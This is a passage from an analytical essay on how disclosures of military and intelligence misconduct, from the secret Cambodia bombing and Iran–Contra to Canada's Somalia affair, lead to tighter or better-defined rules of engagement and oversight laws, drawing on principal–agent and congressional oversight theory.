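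The first disclosure changed no rules. On 9 May 1969 William Beecher reported in the *New York Times* that B-52s had bombed bases in Cambodia. The FBI then tapped the telephones of 13 officials and four journalists to find his sources, but Eisenberg (2024) writes in *This Is Not Frivolous, Mr. Chairman* that the story itself led to nothing.

Knight received two poor ratings for objecting to the false reports, and he resigned after the Air Force passed him over for promotion. In December 1972 he wrote to Senator William Proxmire, who forwarded the letter to Senator Harold Hughes. Sergeant Franks had already written to Hughes about Lavelle's raids. In March 1973 the Senate Armed Services Committee asked the Defense Department for its records of air operations in Cambodia. The department's answer left out every B-52 strike before May 1970. According to a Clemson University bibliography of the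 air war, the committee was "somewhat annoyed" when it discovered the gaps in the figures it had received that spring.

Hughes raised the matter on 12 July 1973, at the committee's hearing on General George Brown's nomination as Air Force chief of staff. Brown asked for a closed session and confirmed the bombing. Four days later James Schlesinger, the new defense secretary, publicly acknowledged it, and Knight testified.

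Laird had left office by then. He said that he had approved "a separate reporting procedure" but no falsification, and had not known that anyone was burning records. In August the committee released a top-secret memorandum of 20 November 1969 from General Earle Wheeler, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, initialled by Laird. Wheeler proposed that 41 B-52s strike Cambodia while others bombed cover targets in South Vietnam and Laos, "thereby providing a credible story for replies to press inquiries". TIME concluded that Laird had approved falsified reporting. He had certainly approved a plan to deceive the press, but the passages that TIME printed contain nothing about burning records, so that part of his denial could still be true.

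Wheeler argued that there had been no "intent to deceive", because the key people in the chain of command knew the truth. That might be a defence under military law, but it does not excuse the incomplete answer to the Senate. A message like the one the Air Force sent its units after the Lavelle affair might have helped Knight refuse to fill in the forms in 1969, but someone else could have done it and the bombing could have continued.

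In July 1974 Representative John Conyers proposed an article of impeachment that charged Nixon with misleading Congress about the secret bombing. According to Eisenberg, nobody on the House Judiciary Committee disputed the facts. Delbert Latta, an Ohio Republican, said that some things inevitably stay off the front page in wartime. John Seiberling, an Ohio Democrat, condemned the deception but did not want to impeach Nixon for the sort of thing earlier presidents had done with impunity. The committee rejected the article by 26 votes to 12, so Congress did not punish Nixon for the bombing and had to rely on rules for the future.

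### Laws that were already under way

Military Times' *A history of the War Powers Resolution* (2026) gives a common account that Nixon's overreach in Cambodia led to the War Powers Resolution of 1973. This is partly right, but it conflates the secret bombing of Cambodia with the public invasion in 1970.

The invasion caused huge protests, and in December 1970 Congress barred American ground troops from Laos and Cambodia. The ban was clear but hard to enforce. At the 1973 hearings, witnesses said that small American teams had kept operating on the ground in both countries until at least April 1972.

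The next measure was the ban on bombing Cambodia. By June 1973 the air war there was public knowledge, and Congress was threatening to cut off its funding. Nixon, weakened by Watergate, agreed on 30 June to end the bombing by 15 August unless Congress approved more. Brown did not confirm the secret raids of 1969 until nearly two weeks after that agreement, so their disclosure cannot explain the cut-off, although it might have made it harder for Nixon to ask for an extension.

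The funding law was strict and easy to apply because it set a date and named the countries it covered. From 15 August it barred spending on combat activities "in or over or from off the shores of" Cambodia, Laos and both Vietnams. B-52s kept bombing until the deadline and then stopped. The courts did little to end the bombing. A federal judge ruled it unlawful on 25 July, in a suit by Representative Elizabeth Holtzman and four Air Force officers, but an appeals court overturned him.

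Congress had also been working on war powers for years. *War Powers Resolution (1973)*, an encyclopedia entry, describes an early House bill that would only have required reports. The Senate took no action on it. A later House version gave the president 72 hours to report and 120 days to obtain approval. The House committee had finished its report on this version by mid-June 1973, a month before Knight testified.

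Disclosure may have helped the bill survive Nixon's veto. The House overrode him on 7 November by 284 votes to 135, four more than the two-thirds it needed. The margin was small enough that anger over the secret bombing could have decided the vote, but so could Watergate, since Nixon had forced out the special prosecutor only weeks before.

The *War Powers Resolution* (1973) requires a president who sends forces into hostilities without a declaration of war to report to Congress in writing within 48 hours, giving the reasons, the legal authority and the expected scope and duration. The president must end the operation within 60 days unless Congress authorises it, with up to 30 more days for a safe withdrawal. Congress can order an earlier end by concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass and the president does not sign.

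The rule on written reports addressed a problem from Cambodia. Nixon had Kissinger brief a handful of congressional leaders, and in 1974 nobody could agree on who they were. In footage held by the WPA Film Library, Holtzman tells the committee that one congressman on the Pentagon's list could not remember being told; another had died. The law now requires the reports to go to the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate.

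A president who wanted to hide an operation could still fail to report it. The 60 days would then run from the date the report was due, but only people who knew about the operation would know when they ended. The law sets no penalty for failing to report or for reporting falsely. It also doesn't clearly settle whether a president may start a war. Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025) notes that some people read the law as allowing 60 days of fighting for any reason. That reading is hard to reconcile with the law's own statements that the president may act alone only in response to an attack on the United States or its forces, and that it gives him no new authority.

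### Army surveillance and the 1971 directive

In January 1970 Christopher Pyle, a former captain who had taught at the Army's intelligence school, disclosed in the *Washington Monthly* that the Army was watching civilian political activity in the United States. He wrote that nearly 1,000 plainclothes investigators were tracking protests from about 300 offices. The Army had expanded this work after the riots of 1967, when civilian officials wanted warning of unrest, but nobody had set firm limits on whom it could watch.

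Senator Sam Ervin opened hearings on 23 February 1971, and the Defense Department issued Directive 5200.27 on 1 March. The subject, timing and remedy all match Pyle's disclosure, so the evidence that disclosure led to the rule is much stronger here than for the War Powers Resolution. But the department wrote the directive itself, so a later secretary could rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

The directive prohibited collecting information on people and organisations outside the department, with exceptions for protecting military property and personnel, checking staff for security clearances and preparing for civil disturbances. Investigators could not watch someone "solely because of lawful advocacy of measures in opposition to Government policy". They also had to destroy most information within 90 days. An investigator could settle many cases from this text. For example, it clearly prohibited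 attending an anti-war speech because the speaker opposed the war.

For other activities, the directive mainly required approval from a higher level. Covert infiltration of a civilian organisation needed permission from the secretary of defense or someone he designated, but the directive gave no criteria for granting it. The word "solely" also meant that an officer who could give a second reason, such as a threat to a nearby base, might still open a file on a lawful protester.

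People the Army had watched won nothing further in court. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the mere existence of the surveillance was not an injury the plaintiffs could sue over.

### Covert action and the president's signature

On 8 September 1974 Seymour Hersh reported in the *New York Times* that the CIA had received authority to spend more than $8 million against the government of Salvador Allende in Chile. Hughes, who had already dealt with Franks and Knight, responded by sponsoring the Hughes–Ryan Amendment with Representative Leo Ryan. Congress approved it in December as part of a foreign aid bill. Hersh's better-known article on CIA spying inside the United States appeared on 22 December, too late to influence the vote.

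The amendment stopped the CIA from spending money on operations abroad, apart from intelligence gathering, "unless and until the President finds that each such operation is important" to national security. The President also had to report each operation to the relevant committees of Congress "in a timely fashion".

Hughes–Ryan made the president responsible for approving covert operations, which earlier presidents had been able to deny knowing about. However, it did not prohibit any particular kind of operation or give the committees a veto. It also applied only to the CIA, did not require the president to put his finding in writing and did not define "timely".

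The Reagan administration used these gaps in the Iran–Contra affair. In November 1985 the CIA helped ship missiles to Iran without a presidential finding. On 5 December Reagan signed one that approved the shipment retroactively. John Poindexter, his national security adviser, later testified that he had torn it up. In January 1986 Reagan signed another finding and told the CIA not to inform Congress. Members learned of the arms sales only after a Lebanese magazine disclosed them in November 1986. White House staff had also diverted some of the proceeds to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, for whom Congress had cut off military aid.

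The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the rest of the executive branch, defended the delay. In December 1986 it concluded that a president had "virtually unfettered discretion" over when to notify Congress. The office made a constitutional argument about secret diplomacy, but under its reading, the word "timely" no longer limited the president in practice.

Congress took almost five years to respond, and President George H. W. Bush refused to sign its first bill. The version he signed on 14 August 1991 is much more precise than Hughes–Ryan. Every finding "shall be in writing", although in an emergency the president may decide orally if someone records the decision at the time and produces a written finding within 48 hours. Otherwise, a finding cannot approve any part of a covert action "which already has occurred". It must name the agencies involved and cannot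 authorise a breach of the Constitution or a statute. The law applies to every department, so the White House can no longer avoid it by using someone other than the CIA.

These provisions closely follow the Iran–Contra disclosures. Under them, a finding like the one Reagan signed on 5 December 1985 could not authorise the earlier shipment, however good his reasons. A lawyer can check compliance with most of the provisions from the finding's text and date.

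Congress left other points open. The president must normally report before an operation begins, but in extraordinary circumstances he may report to only eight congressional leaders. If he gives no advance notice, he must explain the delay and inform Congress "in a timely fashion," a disputed phrase kept from 1974. The law defines covert action as activity meant to influence conditions abroad without public acknowledgement of the American role, but it excludes "traditional" military activities. A government lawyer could plausibly argue that a repeat of the secret Cambodian bombing was a traditional military activity. It would then need no written finding, and the War Powers Resolution would again be the main safeguard.

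### What counts as hostilities?

Congress tightened the findings law after a president exploited its gaps. Congress has never amended the War Powers Resolution, whose 60-day clock starts with "hostilities", a term the resolution does not define.

The House committee explained in its 1973 report that it had replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because the new word was broader and could cover a confrontation in which nobody had yet fired but there was a clear danger of fighting. The law did not include this explanation. In 1975 the State Department gave Congress a narrower working definition, which required American units to be "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with an enemy. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) traces how presidents of both parties have since kept operations going past the deadline.

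| Operation | President | Argument about the 60-day limit |
|---|---|---|
| Clashes with Iran in the Persian Gulf, 1987–88 | Reagan | Each clash was a separate event, so each report started a new clock |
| Air strikes in Libya, 2011 | Obama | The limited American part in a NATO campaign was not hostilities |
| Early strikes on Islamic State, 2014 | Obama | Each operation had its own report, until the administration relied on a 2001 law instead |
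| Strikes on militias in Iraq and Syria, 2023–24 | Biden | Each round of retaliation was a separate event |
| War with Iran, 2026 | Trump | A ceasefire had ended the hostilities |

The Trump administration also denied that its strikes on alleged drug boats in 2025 were hostilities.

The Obama administration gave four reasons why its Libyan campaign did not amount to hostilities: the mission was limited, American forces faced little danger, the absence of ground troops made escalation unlikely, and only certain kinds of air strikes were allowed. Under this reading, a country could bomb another for months without being in hostilities if the other side could not return fire. The administration's own Office of Legal Counsel disagreed with the reading, and the administration had initially reported the same campaign as hostilities.

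The 2026 dispute was over the effect of a ceasefire. The war with Iran began on 28 February, and President Trump announced a ceasefire on 7 April. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators on 30 April that the clock "pauses or stops" during a ceasefire, according to PBS. The next day Trump wrote to Congress that there had been no exchange of fire since 7 April and that the hostilities had "terminated", according to Axios's *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"* (2026).

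This argument fails even under the State Department's narrow definition of hostilities. On 19 April a US destroyer enforcing a naval blockade fired on an Iranian ship, which marines then seized. On 4 May American forces destroyed six Iranian speedboats. The next day the chairman of the Joint Chiefs said that Iran had attacked American forces more than ten times since the ceasefire. *Letter to OLC* (2026), from Senator Kelly's office, argues that the blockade and the continuing use of force were both hostilities. In July Trump notified Congress of renewed strikes. Critics quoted in Wilkins's *‘Not How It Works’* (2026) saw the notification as an attempt to restart the clock.

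The executive branch has a better case on the general meaning of "hostilities" than on these facts. Congress chose not to define the word, and a committee report is weaker authority than a statute. Even Just Security, whose contributors reject the narrow reading, concedes that Congress would be on much stronger ground if the broad definition were in the law. The State Department told Congress how it understood the term in 1975, and Congress has had half a century to correct it. The Resolution also disclaims any intent to change the president's constitutional authority, so his lawyers can argue that a narrow reading avoids a constitutional conflict. Executive Functions' *Trump's Interpretation of the War Powers Resolution Is Wrong But Not Crazy* takes a middle position on the 2026 claim.

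Government lawyers have given the time limit some weight. The Office of Legal Counsel accepted in 1980 that Congress could, as a general matter, impose a 60-day limit. To decide whether an operation is large enough to be a war in the constitutional sense, the office looks at its nature, scope and duration. At a Brookings discussion, the lawyer Christopher Fonzone said that the War Powers time limit was the most concrete reference point for this judgement. The limit may therefore influence how lawyers assess a planned operation, even if presidents later find ways around it.

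In 1983, Congress lost much of its power to end military operations when the Supreme Court ruled against legislative vetoes in an immigration case. Most lawyers think the ruling also made unenforceable the concurrent resolutions that Congress could use under the War Powers Resolution to order troops withdrawn. Congress can still pass a joint resolution, but the president can veto it, so opponents of a war may need two-thirds of both chambers to stop a war that a simple majority never approved. Members of Congress have not been able to enforce the law through the courts either. The Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* describes their failed attempt to do so over the bombing of Yugoslavia.

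On 23 June 2026 the Senate adopted a House-passed concurrent resolution against the Iran war. CBS News' *Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump* (2026) describes it as the first such measure to pass both chambers. Trump ignored it, as Murray reports in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump’s war in Iran*. The Senate rejected another resolution on 19 November by 51 votes to 48. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, voted against it, arguing that the operation did not meet the legal definition of hostilities, although the War Powers Resolution does not define the term. Hindustan Times' *US Senate Republicans block resolution seeking to end Trump's military operations* (2026) adds that Hawley was open to cutting off money for offensive operations.

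Democrats were by then planning to use a funding deadline on 11 December, much as Congress had used its control of money in 1973. Senator Peter Welch of Vermont warned that a cut-off might not be enough, because the president can move funds within the Pentagon. The 1973 ban dealt with this by covering both new money and money Congress had already appropriated. It also applied to all combat activities in a named area, whereas an amendment led by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would stop spending on "offensive" operations. The administration could call a blockade or a strike on a speedboat defensive, so Congress would also need to define that word.

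## Through what steps does a disclosure become a new operating rule?

In the American cases, disclosure tends to set off the same sequence. The command restates or suspends the authority in question, and an inquiry assigns fault. Approval then moves to a higher level, and the legislature may eventually write a lasting rule. The first step can come quickly, as when Lavelle stopped his unauthorised strikes within three days of a sergeant's letter reaching the Air Force's chief of staff. Legislation can take much longer. After Iran–Contra, Congress took almost five years to rewrite the law on covert action.

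| Step | Who acts | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restate or suspend authority | The command | Lavelle halts the strikes, and Moorer repeats the rule | 1–3 days and 13 days after the letter reached the chief of staff |
| Assign fault | An inspector, then senior officers or civilians | General Wilson confirms the allegations against Lavelle | 15 days after the letter arrived |
| Raise the approval level | A department head or the president | A directive requires the defense secretary's permission for covert infiltration of civilian groups | About 14 months after Pyle's article on Army surveillance |
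| Write a lasting rule | The legislature | Congress requires written findings for covert action | Almost 5 years after the arms sales to Iran became public |

The sequence is a rough pattern drawn from a handful of cases. The steps can overlap. Moorer, for example, sent his reminder two days before Wilson reported. Sometimes a disclosure leads to none of them, as when the *New York Times* first reported the bombing of Cambodia in 1969.

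### Why the first steps take days

A senior officer can restate a rule on his own, in one message, before anyone has established what happened. He does not have to say who broke the rule or what its disputed words mean, and Moorer did neither in his message of March 1972.

Commanders may tighten the rules they receive but not loosen them. A worried general can therefore forbid a type of strike the same day, while an officer who wants a ruling that might permit more must ask whoever issued the rule and wait for an answer. This alone would make a tighter rule the first response to most scandals, even if nobody involved thought the old one too loose.

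Quick changes are usually to messages and local orders. Just Security explains that the orders for each theatre derive from the standing rules of engagement, which the Joint Chiefs first published in 1994 and last updated in 2005. A scandal can change what pilots may do in one theatre within days without changing the standing rules.

How long an inquiry takes depends on what it has to find out. Wilson needed two weeks to establish that a wing had filed false reports. Determining what Lavelle's superiors had known and encouraged was much harder, and a committee was still working on it four decades later.

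Moving approval upwards is attractive because officials can do it without defining anything. E-International Relations' *Evaluating Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* describes centralised authority and heavier legal procedure as the standard remedies when Congress tries to repair an organisation after a scandal. But approval cannot move higher within the executive branch if it already rests with the president. In December 2005 the press revealed that the National Security Agency was eavesdropping without warrants. President Bush answered that he personally reviewed the programme about every 45 days and had briefed eight congressional leaders on it more than 12 times. According to E-International Relations, the administration announced in January 2007, with Democrats back in control of Congress, that it was placing the programme under the special court that reviews national-security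 wiretaps.

### Why the last step takes months or years

A president can change the rules for his own agencies by signing an order, but Congress needs a majority in both chambers and then either the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. *Governing in the Absence of Angels* (Johnson, 2003) shows this difference in the response to a 1974 *New York Times* report that the CIA had spied inside the United States. Johnson, a political scientist, worked for the Senate committee that investigated the charges. The Ford administration ran its own inquiry, set up an oversight board in the White House and prohibited assassination plots. Congress created a permanent intelligence committee in the Senate in 1976 and another in the House in 1977, then set up a court to review intelligence wiretaps in 1978. In 1980 it passed a three-page general law on intelligence oversight instead of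 the 276-page charter for the intelligence agencies that reformers had wanted.

Congress acted unusually quickly on the Hughes–Ryan Amendment, attaching it to a foreign aid bill about three months after the disclosures about Chile. The 1991 law took far longer and is far more exact, but taking longer doesn't always produce a more precise law. Congress worked on the War Powers Resolution for years and still left "hostilities" undefined.

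Feinstein argues in *Congress in the Administrative State* that oversight has a significant effect on what agencies do, so hearings may change behaviour well before Congress passes a statute.

### Fire alarms and police patrols

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) gives the best-known explanation of why Congress starts so late. It distinguishes two ways of supervising an agency. In "police-patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of the agency's work on its own initiative to find and deter violations. In "fire-alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine the agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy. Congress then responds to the complaints.

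McCubbins and Schwartz found that Congress mostly relied on alarms. Its members have good reason to, because patrols take time and usually turn up nothing that voters would notice. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) cites the political scientist Morris Fiorina on how little electoral reward this work brings, and adds that fire-alarm oversight "grabs headlines".

The theory also gives an innocent explanation for unclear rules. Legislators often state their goals so loosely that nobody can tell whether an agency has violated them until someone complains. The complaint gives Congress a concrete case in which to spell out what it meant. If this is right, rules should start vague and become clearer after each complaint. Hall and Miler (2008) point to research that similarly implies that legislators write more specific statutes to limit an agency's discretion when they doubt its future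 loyalty.

The law on covert action developed in this way between 1974 and 1991. Decades of alarms about war powers, however, have not led Congress to amend the statute. An alarm may be necessary for a better-defined rule, but it is not sufficient.

Fire alarms also work less well for rules of engagement than for most government activity. Unlike a farmer who can read the regulation he thinks an agency has broken, outsiders who see a bomb hit a village cannot look up whether the pilot had permission. Benvenisti and Cohen (2014) argue in *War is Governance* that governments accept international laws of war partly to control their own forces, because outsiders can then act as fire alarms. This works for unlawful attacks because the laws of war are public, but not for strikes on lawful targets that the rules of engagement had put off limits, as most of Lavelle's targets were. Only insiders could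 have reported those strikes, and in practice one sergeant did.

Other research has found more patrolling than McCubbins and Schwartz did. Joel Aberbach's data on domestic policy, which Johnson summarises, suggest that patrols had overtaken alarms in later Congresses. Johnson counts about three years of intense, scandal-driven investigation of the intelligence agencies between 1975 and 2003, compared with 28 years of routine patrolling of varying quality.

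Routine oversight did not uncover Iran–Contra. The leaders of the intelligence committees heard rumours of a secret operation and asked White House staff about them in person. The staff denied everything, and the committee leaders believed them. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes a divide between scholars who assume that officials will systematically use their expertise to mislead legislators and scholars who assume that oversight is enough to prevent it. So far, the record on secret operations supports the first view.

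### Civilians as employers, officers as employees

McCubbins and Schwartz wrote about Congress and its agencies, and Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2005) applies similar reasoning to the armed forces. Feaver treats civilian leaders as a principal, who delegates a job, and the military as the agent, who carries it out. An agent is "working" when it does what the principal wants and "shirking" when it follows its own preferences instead, however hard it works at them. In Feaver's theory, whether officers obey depends on how likely they think civilians are to catch and punish them.

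Officers and civilians can want different things in good faith. Benvenisti and Cohen observe that a president has to think about the peace after the war, a commander about the war as a whole, and a foot soldier about surviving the next assault. Lavelle's main worry was losing aircrews to missiles, so he wanted to hit the missiles first.

*Civilian Rumsfeld*, the Ashbrook Center's review of Feaver's book, summarises his rule that the harder monitoring is, the less intrusive it will be. This fits the sequence of steps quite well. Before a disclosure, finding out what aircraft are doing over a distant country would take civilians staff and time, and cause friction with the generals. A whistleblower gives them that information without the effort. Once officers know that civilians are watching, shirking immediately becomes riskier, which is why a commander may stop before anyone orders him to.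 Moving approval upwards makes the monitoring more intrusive but slows decisions.

Feaver's theory implies that clear rules are easier to enforce, because civilians can punish shirking only if they can recognise it. Under an unclear rule, an officer can always say he was doing what civilians wanted. Lavelle could say this about the strikes, but the false reports raised no difficult question of interpretation.

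Detection does not always lead to punishment. In *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, Bessner and Lorber (2012) compare two generals who they believe were clearly insubordinate. Douglas MacArthur defied President Truman during the Korean War, and Truman dismissed him. Colin Powell blocked President Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly but remained chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

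The theory works least well when the civilians disagree with one another or want something they will not put in writing. Lavelle was shirking under the written rule, but Nixon privately wanted a much looser one. The B-52 crews over Cambodia were certainly working for the president, while Congress, which was funding the bombing, received false figures.

### Shocks

*Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes* (Slick, 2018), a former CIA officer's review of Johnson's book *Spy Watching*, describes Johnson's theory of how long Congress pays attention. A scandal or failure shocks Congress into a short and very public investigation. Congress then monitors closely for a period and sometimes passes new laws. Eventually it turns to other subjects and its monitoring lapses, which makes another scandal more likely.

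In Johnson's view, sustained coverage turns a disclosure into a shock. The *New York Times* ran about 200 stories on the CIA between June and December 1974, nine of them on the front page in December alone. Of the twelve main measures on intelligence between 1974 and 2006, counting critical reports as well as laws, eleven followed a shock. The agencies had asked for the other, a 1982 law protecting the identities of intelligence officers.

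This tally shows that new rules rarely arrive without a shock, but because it starts from the rules, it cannot show how often a shock produces them. Slick reports that Johnson acknowledges an awkward case in Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked details of electronic surveillance programmes. The leaks were front-page news for months, yet the legislative response was modest. *An Era of Inquiry*, a draft paper on the investigations of 1975, re-examines the shock-centred account by looking for causes in the decades of oversight around them.

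Personalities may explain some of the variation. Edward Boland, the first chairman of the House intelligence committee, often tried to stifle aggressive oversight until junior members pushed him to act. After clashing with the head of the CIA over Nicaragua, he sponsored the laws that cut off money for covert action there.

The shock theory explains less about whether the new rules will be clear, though it suggests that drafters have limited time before attention fades and bargaining takes over. Johnson, in *National Security Intelligence in a Democratic Framework*, credits the 1980 oversight law with setting "clearer boundaries" for the agencies. In his earlier paper, he noted that its preamble, a compromise between Congress and the White House, seemed to let the president ignore the law if it interfered with his constitutional duties. Both descriptions are fair, because the law specified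 more exactly than Hughes–Ryan who had to hear about a covert action and when, but was less clear about whether the president had to comply.

### Do superiors keep rules vague on purpose?

Many officers suspect that their superiors like unclear rules because they can take credit if an operation succeeds and deny approving it if it fails. Some powerful people did prefer not to know. In 1973 the head of the CIA tried to give a full account of its operations abroad to Senator John Stennis, chairman of the Senate committee that had judged Lavelle the year before. By Johnson's account, Stennis replied, "Just go ahead and do it, but I don't want to know!"

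But Stennis was avoiding information, not writing a vague rule. In February 1972, Nixon changed the protective reaction rule orally to conceal the change, which would have worked just as well if the rule had been precise.

Vague wording also has more ordinary causes. The drafters may not foresee the case that later matters, as nobody writing in 1970 seems to have foreseen linked radars. Or two sides may agree on a word because each expects to read it differently, as with the preamble of 1980. A superior's response to a direct question from a subordinate can help distinguish these cases from deliberate vagueness. If he has overlooked something, he can answer. If he repeats the original words, suspicion is reasonable, though he may only be avoiding a fight with his own superiors. Deniability is a plausible motive in particular cases, but the evidence does not establish it as the usual reason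 for unclear rules.

### A worked example

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how the clarity of a rule and the chance of detection interact. A commander gains 1 from carrying out an attack. If investigators later judge the attack unauthorised, he loses 10. Let *p* be the chance of an investigation, and let *q* be the chance that the investigators judge the attack unauthorised. He attacks when

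1 > *p* × *q* × 10

He is considering two attacks. His superiors meant to allow one (the intended act) and prohibit the other (the forbidden act). Under a vague rule, investigators often misjudge what the superiors meant, so *q* is 0.3 for the intended act and 0.7 for the forbidden one. Under a clear rule, *q* is 0.02 and 0.98, respectively.

| Rule | *p* | Expected cost of intended act | Expected cost of forbidden act | What the commander does |
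|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Both |
| Vague | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | Neither |
| Clear | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | Both |
| Clear | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4.9 | Only the intended act |

When investigations are rare, the commander does as he likes whether the rule is clear or vague. Clearer wording raises the expected penalty for the forbidden act from 0.7 to 0.98, which is still less than he gains from it. When investigations are common and the rule is vague, he stops doing even what his superiors want. Of the four combinations, only a clear rule with common investigations leads him to act as his superiors intended.

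With these numbers, the vague rule works as well as a clear one when *p* is between about 0.14 and 0.33. In that range, the commander gives up the forbidden act but still carries out the intended one. Above it, the commander gives up both. Superiors would therefore have to keep the level of scrutiny within that range, and a scandal can easily push it out. Under the clear rule, any *p* above about 0.10 is enough to stop the forbidden act, and the commander never has to give up the intended one.

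A disclosure immediately raises *p* because inspectors arrive and reporters ask questions. If the command only restates a vague rule, *q* does not change, and the force goes from doing both the legitimate and the forbidden act to doing neither. Officers will then complain, with some justification, that the new caution makes them pass up legitimate targets. They can pursue those targets again when somebody clarifies the rule or the investigators lose interest, but if the investigators lose interest, the forbidden act can return too.

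In the example, the commander carries out the forbidden act under the vague rule but not under the clear one when *p* is between about 0.10 and 0.14. This range is narrow, so if a superior secretly wants the act done, vague wording would do more to protect the superior from blame afterwards than to make the act happen.

### What the example leaves out

In the example, the commander gains equally little from either act, but Lavelle believed that his strikes were saving aircrews. If the gain is 5 instead of 1, a commander facing a clear rule and a 50 per cent chance of investigation still carries out the forbidden act, because his expected loss is 4.9. The example also leaves out the harm that follows if he holds back from an attack his superiors wanted, and the possibility that he asks them for a ruling.

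Commanders also usually choose how far to go, not just whether to act. *More monitoring can induce less effort* (Cowen and Glazer, 1996) shows that better information can increase shirking if the penalty rises sharply beyond a certain level. A plausible reason is that an agent who knows exactly where the limit is, and trusts the measurement, can go right up to it, while someone unsure of either would keep a margin. An exact limit may therefore lead to more attacks just inside it.

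Units can also change the chance of an investigation. The wing at Udorn lowered it by reporting gunfire that had never happened. A commander planning a forbidden act has more reason to falsify reports than one planning an act the rules are meant to allow.

The largest omission is that people also act on norms. The American Interest's *Principled Agents* (2013) criticises principal–agent models in general for this, arguing that good performance in many organisations that work well comes more from values and social habits than from incentives. An unrelated article with the same title, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Principled Agents* (2017), adds the culture of each military service to the agency theory of civil–military relations. Norms could make a commander obey a rule that nobody enforces, or protect his crews regardless of the rule. They also affect whether anyone reports him.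 Major Knight wrote to a senator about the false records on Cambodia even though objecting to them had already damaged his career.

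## Do the new rules become better defined or merely tighter?

In the commander's-choice example, restating a vague rule after a scandal stopped legitimate attacks as well as forbidden ones. A real command can avoid this if its next text settles the question that caused the trouble. Comparing the old and new texts on four points shows whether it does:

1. Does the text name the action it permits?
2. Who must approve the action?
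3. Can a reader decide a borderline case from the text alone?
4. What must the unit report?

A rule becomes tighter when approval moves to a higher rank, and better defined when it gives clearer answers on the other three points. People who write a rule after a scandal usually have that scandal in mind, so the rule will probably settle the case that prompted it. A fairer test of the third point also uses a case the drafters had not recently dealt with.

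### The Somalia affair

In December 1992 Canada sent a battle group built around the Canadian Airborne Regiment to Somalia, as part of an American-led force protecting famine relief. On the night of 4 March 1993, its soldiers shot two Somalis at the Canadian compound in Belet Huen, killing Ahmed Aruush. Twelve days later, soldiers there tortured a Somali teenager, Shidane Arone, to death. The killings became a national scandal, and the government eventually set up a commission of inquiry.

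According to the chapter on rules of engagement in the Somalia Inquiry's *Dishonoured Legacy* (1997), staff in Ottawa wrote the rules in under a week (5 to 11 December 1992). They had no Canadian doctrine on drafting such rules and no detailed definition of the mission. The rules allowed "deadly force" against a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act included an attack on Canadian property or relief supplies, but it was unclear whether this covered a thief who crept through the wire. The rules also did not cover what a soldier should do once an intruder ran away.

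Captain McMillan, the naval officer who drafted the rules, left out examples on purpose. He explained that including them could have caused problems if he had missed a relevant scenario. The American rules for the same operation did include examples.

The soldiers had no training on the rules before they left Canada. They carried summary cards, but at least three versions were in circulation. One made the use of force depend on necessity and proportionality, and others did not mention either. Some of the advance party received their cards as they boarded the bus to leave.

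Each commander then interpreted the undefined parts of the rules in his own way. Lieutenant-Colonel Carol Mathieu, who led the battle group, advised that a person showed hostile intent by holding a weapon parallel to the ground. One of his squadron commanders found this unworkable because many Somalis in his area carried weapons. Even within the platoon involved in the March shooting, a sergeant believed his men could shoot infiltrators who did not threaten them, while a master corporal thought they could shoot saboteurs but not thieves.

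On 28 January 1993 Mathieu told an orders meeting that soldiers could use deadly force against Somalis found inside the compound or running off with Canadian "kit", whether or not they were armed. Nobody defined kit, and some soldiers thought it included water bottles. Mathieu added that they should aim at the legs, although soldiers train to shoot at the centre of the body. His company commanders agreed among themselves not to shoot at children. Only the chief of the defence staff, Canada's most senior officer, could change the rules, and the Inquiry concluded that Mathieu had clearly exceeded what the drafters intended.

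Unclear wording does not explain everything that happened. The Inquiry held that no proper understanding of the rules could justify using food to lure Somalis into the compound and trap them. It also bluntly condemned shooting unarmed people in the back as they fled. Unclear rules about thieves could not have led anyone to think he was allowed to torture a prisoner.

#### What changed in the text

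The army first defended the rules. McMillan reviewed his own work and reported on 20 March that it needed no changes. A military lawyer, Lieutenant-Colonel Watkin, disagreed in April. He wanted the rules to provide for a graduated response, require soldiers to stop when a threat ended, and treat property and fleeing thieves separately. Ten days later Vice-Admiral Larry Murray, the deputy chief of the defence staff, declared the existing rules suitable. On 23 May, almost three months after the shooting, Mathieu wrote in his notebook that there still seemed to be "some confusion" about looters.

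The Canadian Forces' *Joint Doctrine Manual* (2001) deals with nearly everything Watkin raised. It limits self-defence to protecting people, not property. Soldiers may use force to protect supplies only if the rules for their mission specifically allow it, and they may generally use deadly force only for property with a designated special status. These rules would have settled the argument about water bottles. In peacetime operations, which include most peacekeeping, soldiers must stop using force when the threat ends, so a sentry could not shoot a thief who was running away.

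Suppose a man cuts through the wire at night and walks towards a fuel store with a knife. The manual gives seven examples of hostile intent, but the only one that obviously helps the sentry is a weapon pointed directly at someone. Others, such as the sound of a submarine opening its torpedo doors, are about ships and aircraft. The sentry must normally shout a warning first, and he still has to judge whether he reasonably fears death or serious injury. The drafters accepted that intent is harder to recognise than an act and recommended that each mission have its own criteria.

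Approval also moved upwards. In 1992 units usually prepared their own cards, and headquarters vetted them afterwards. Under the 2001 manual, the deputy chief of the defence staff must approve a card before anyone distributes it, and no commander may issue guidance more permissive than the rules. But the manual allows a commander to put rules into effect without prior approval if communications fail and delay would endanger the force or the mission, provided the rules stay within the mandate.

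Reporting also became more exact. After any shooting, the unit must send headquarters a report of who fired, at whom and why, and protect the scene until military police arrive. In March 1993, according to the Somalia Inquiry's *Executive Summary* (1997), Mathieu chose one of his own captains to investigate the shooting, and the captain praised the platoon.

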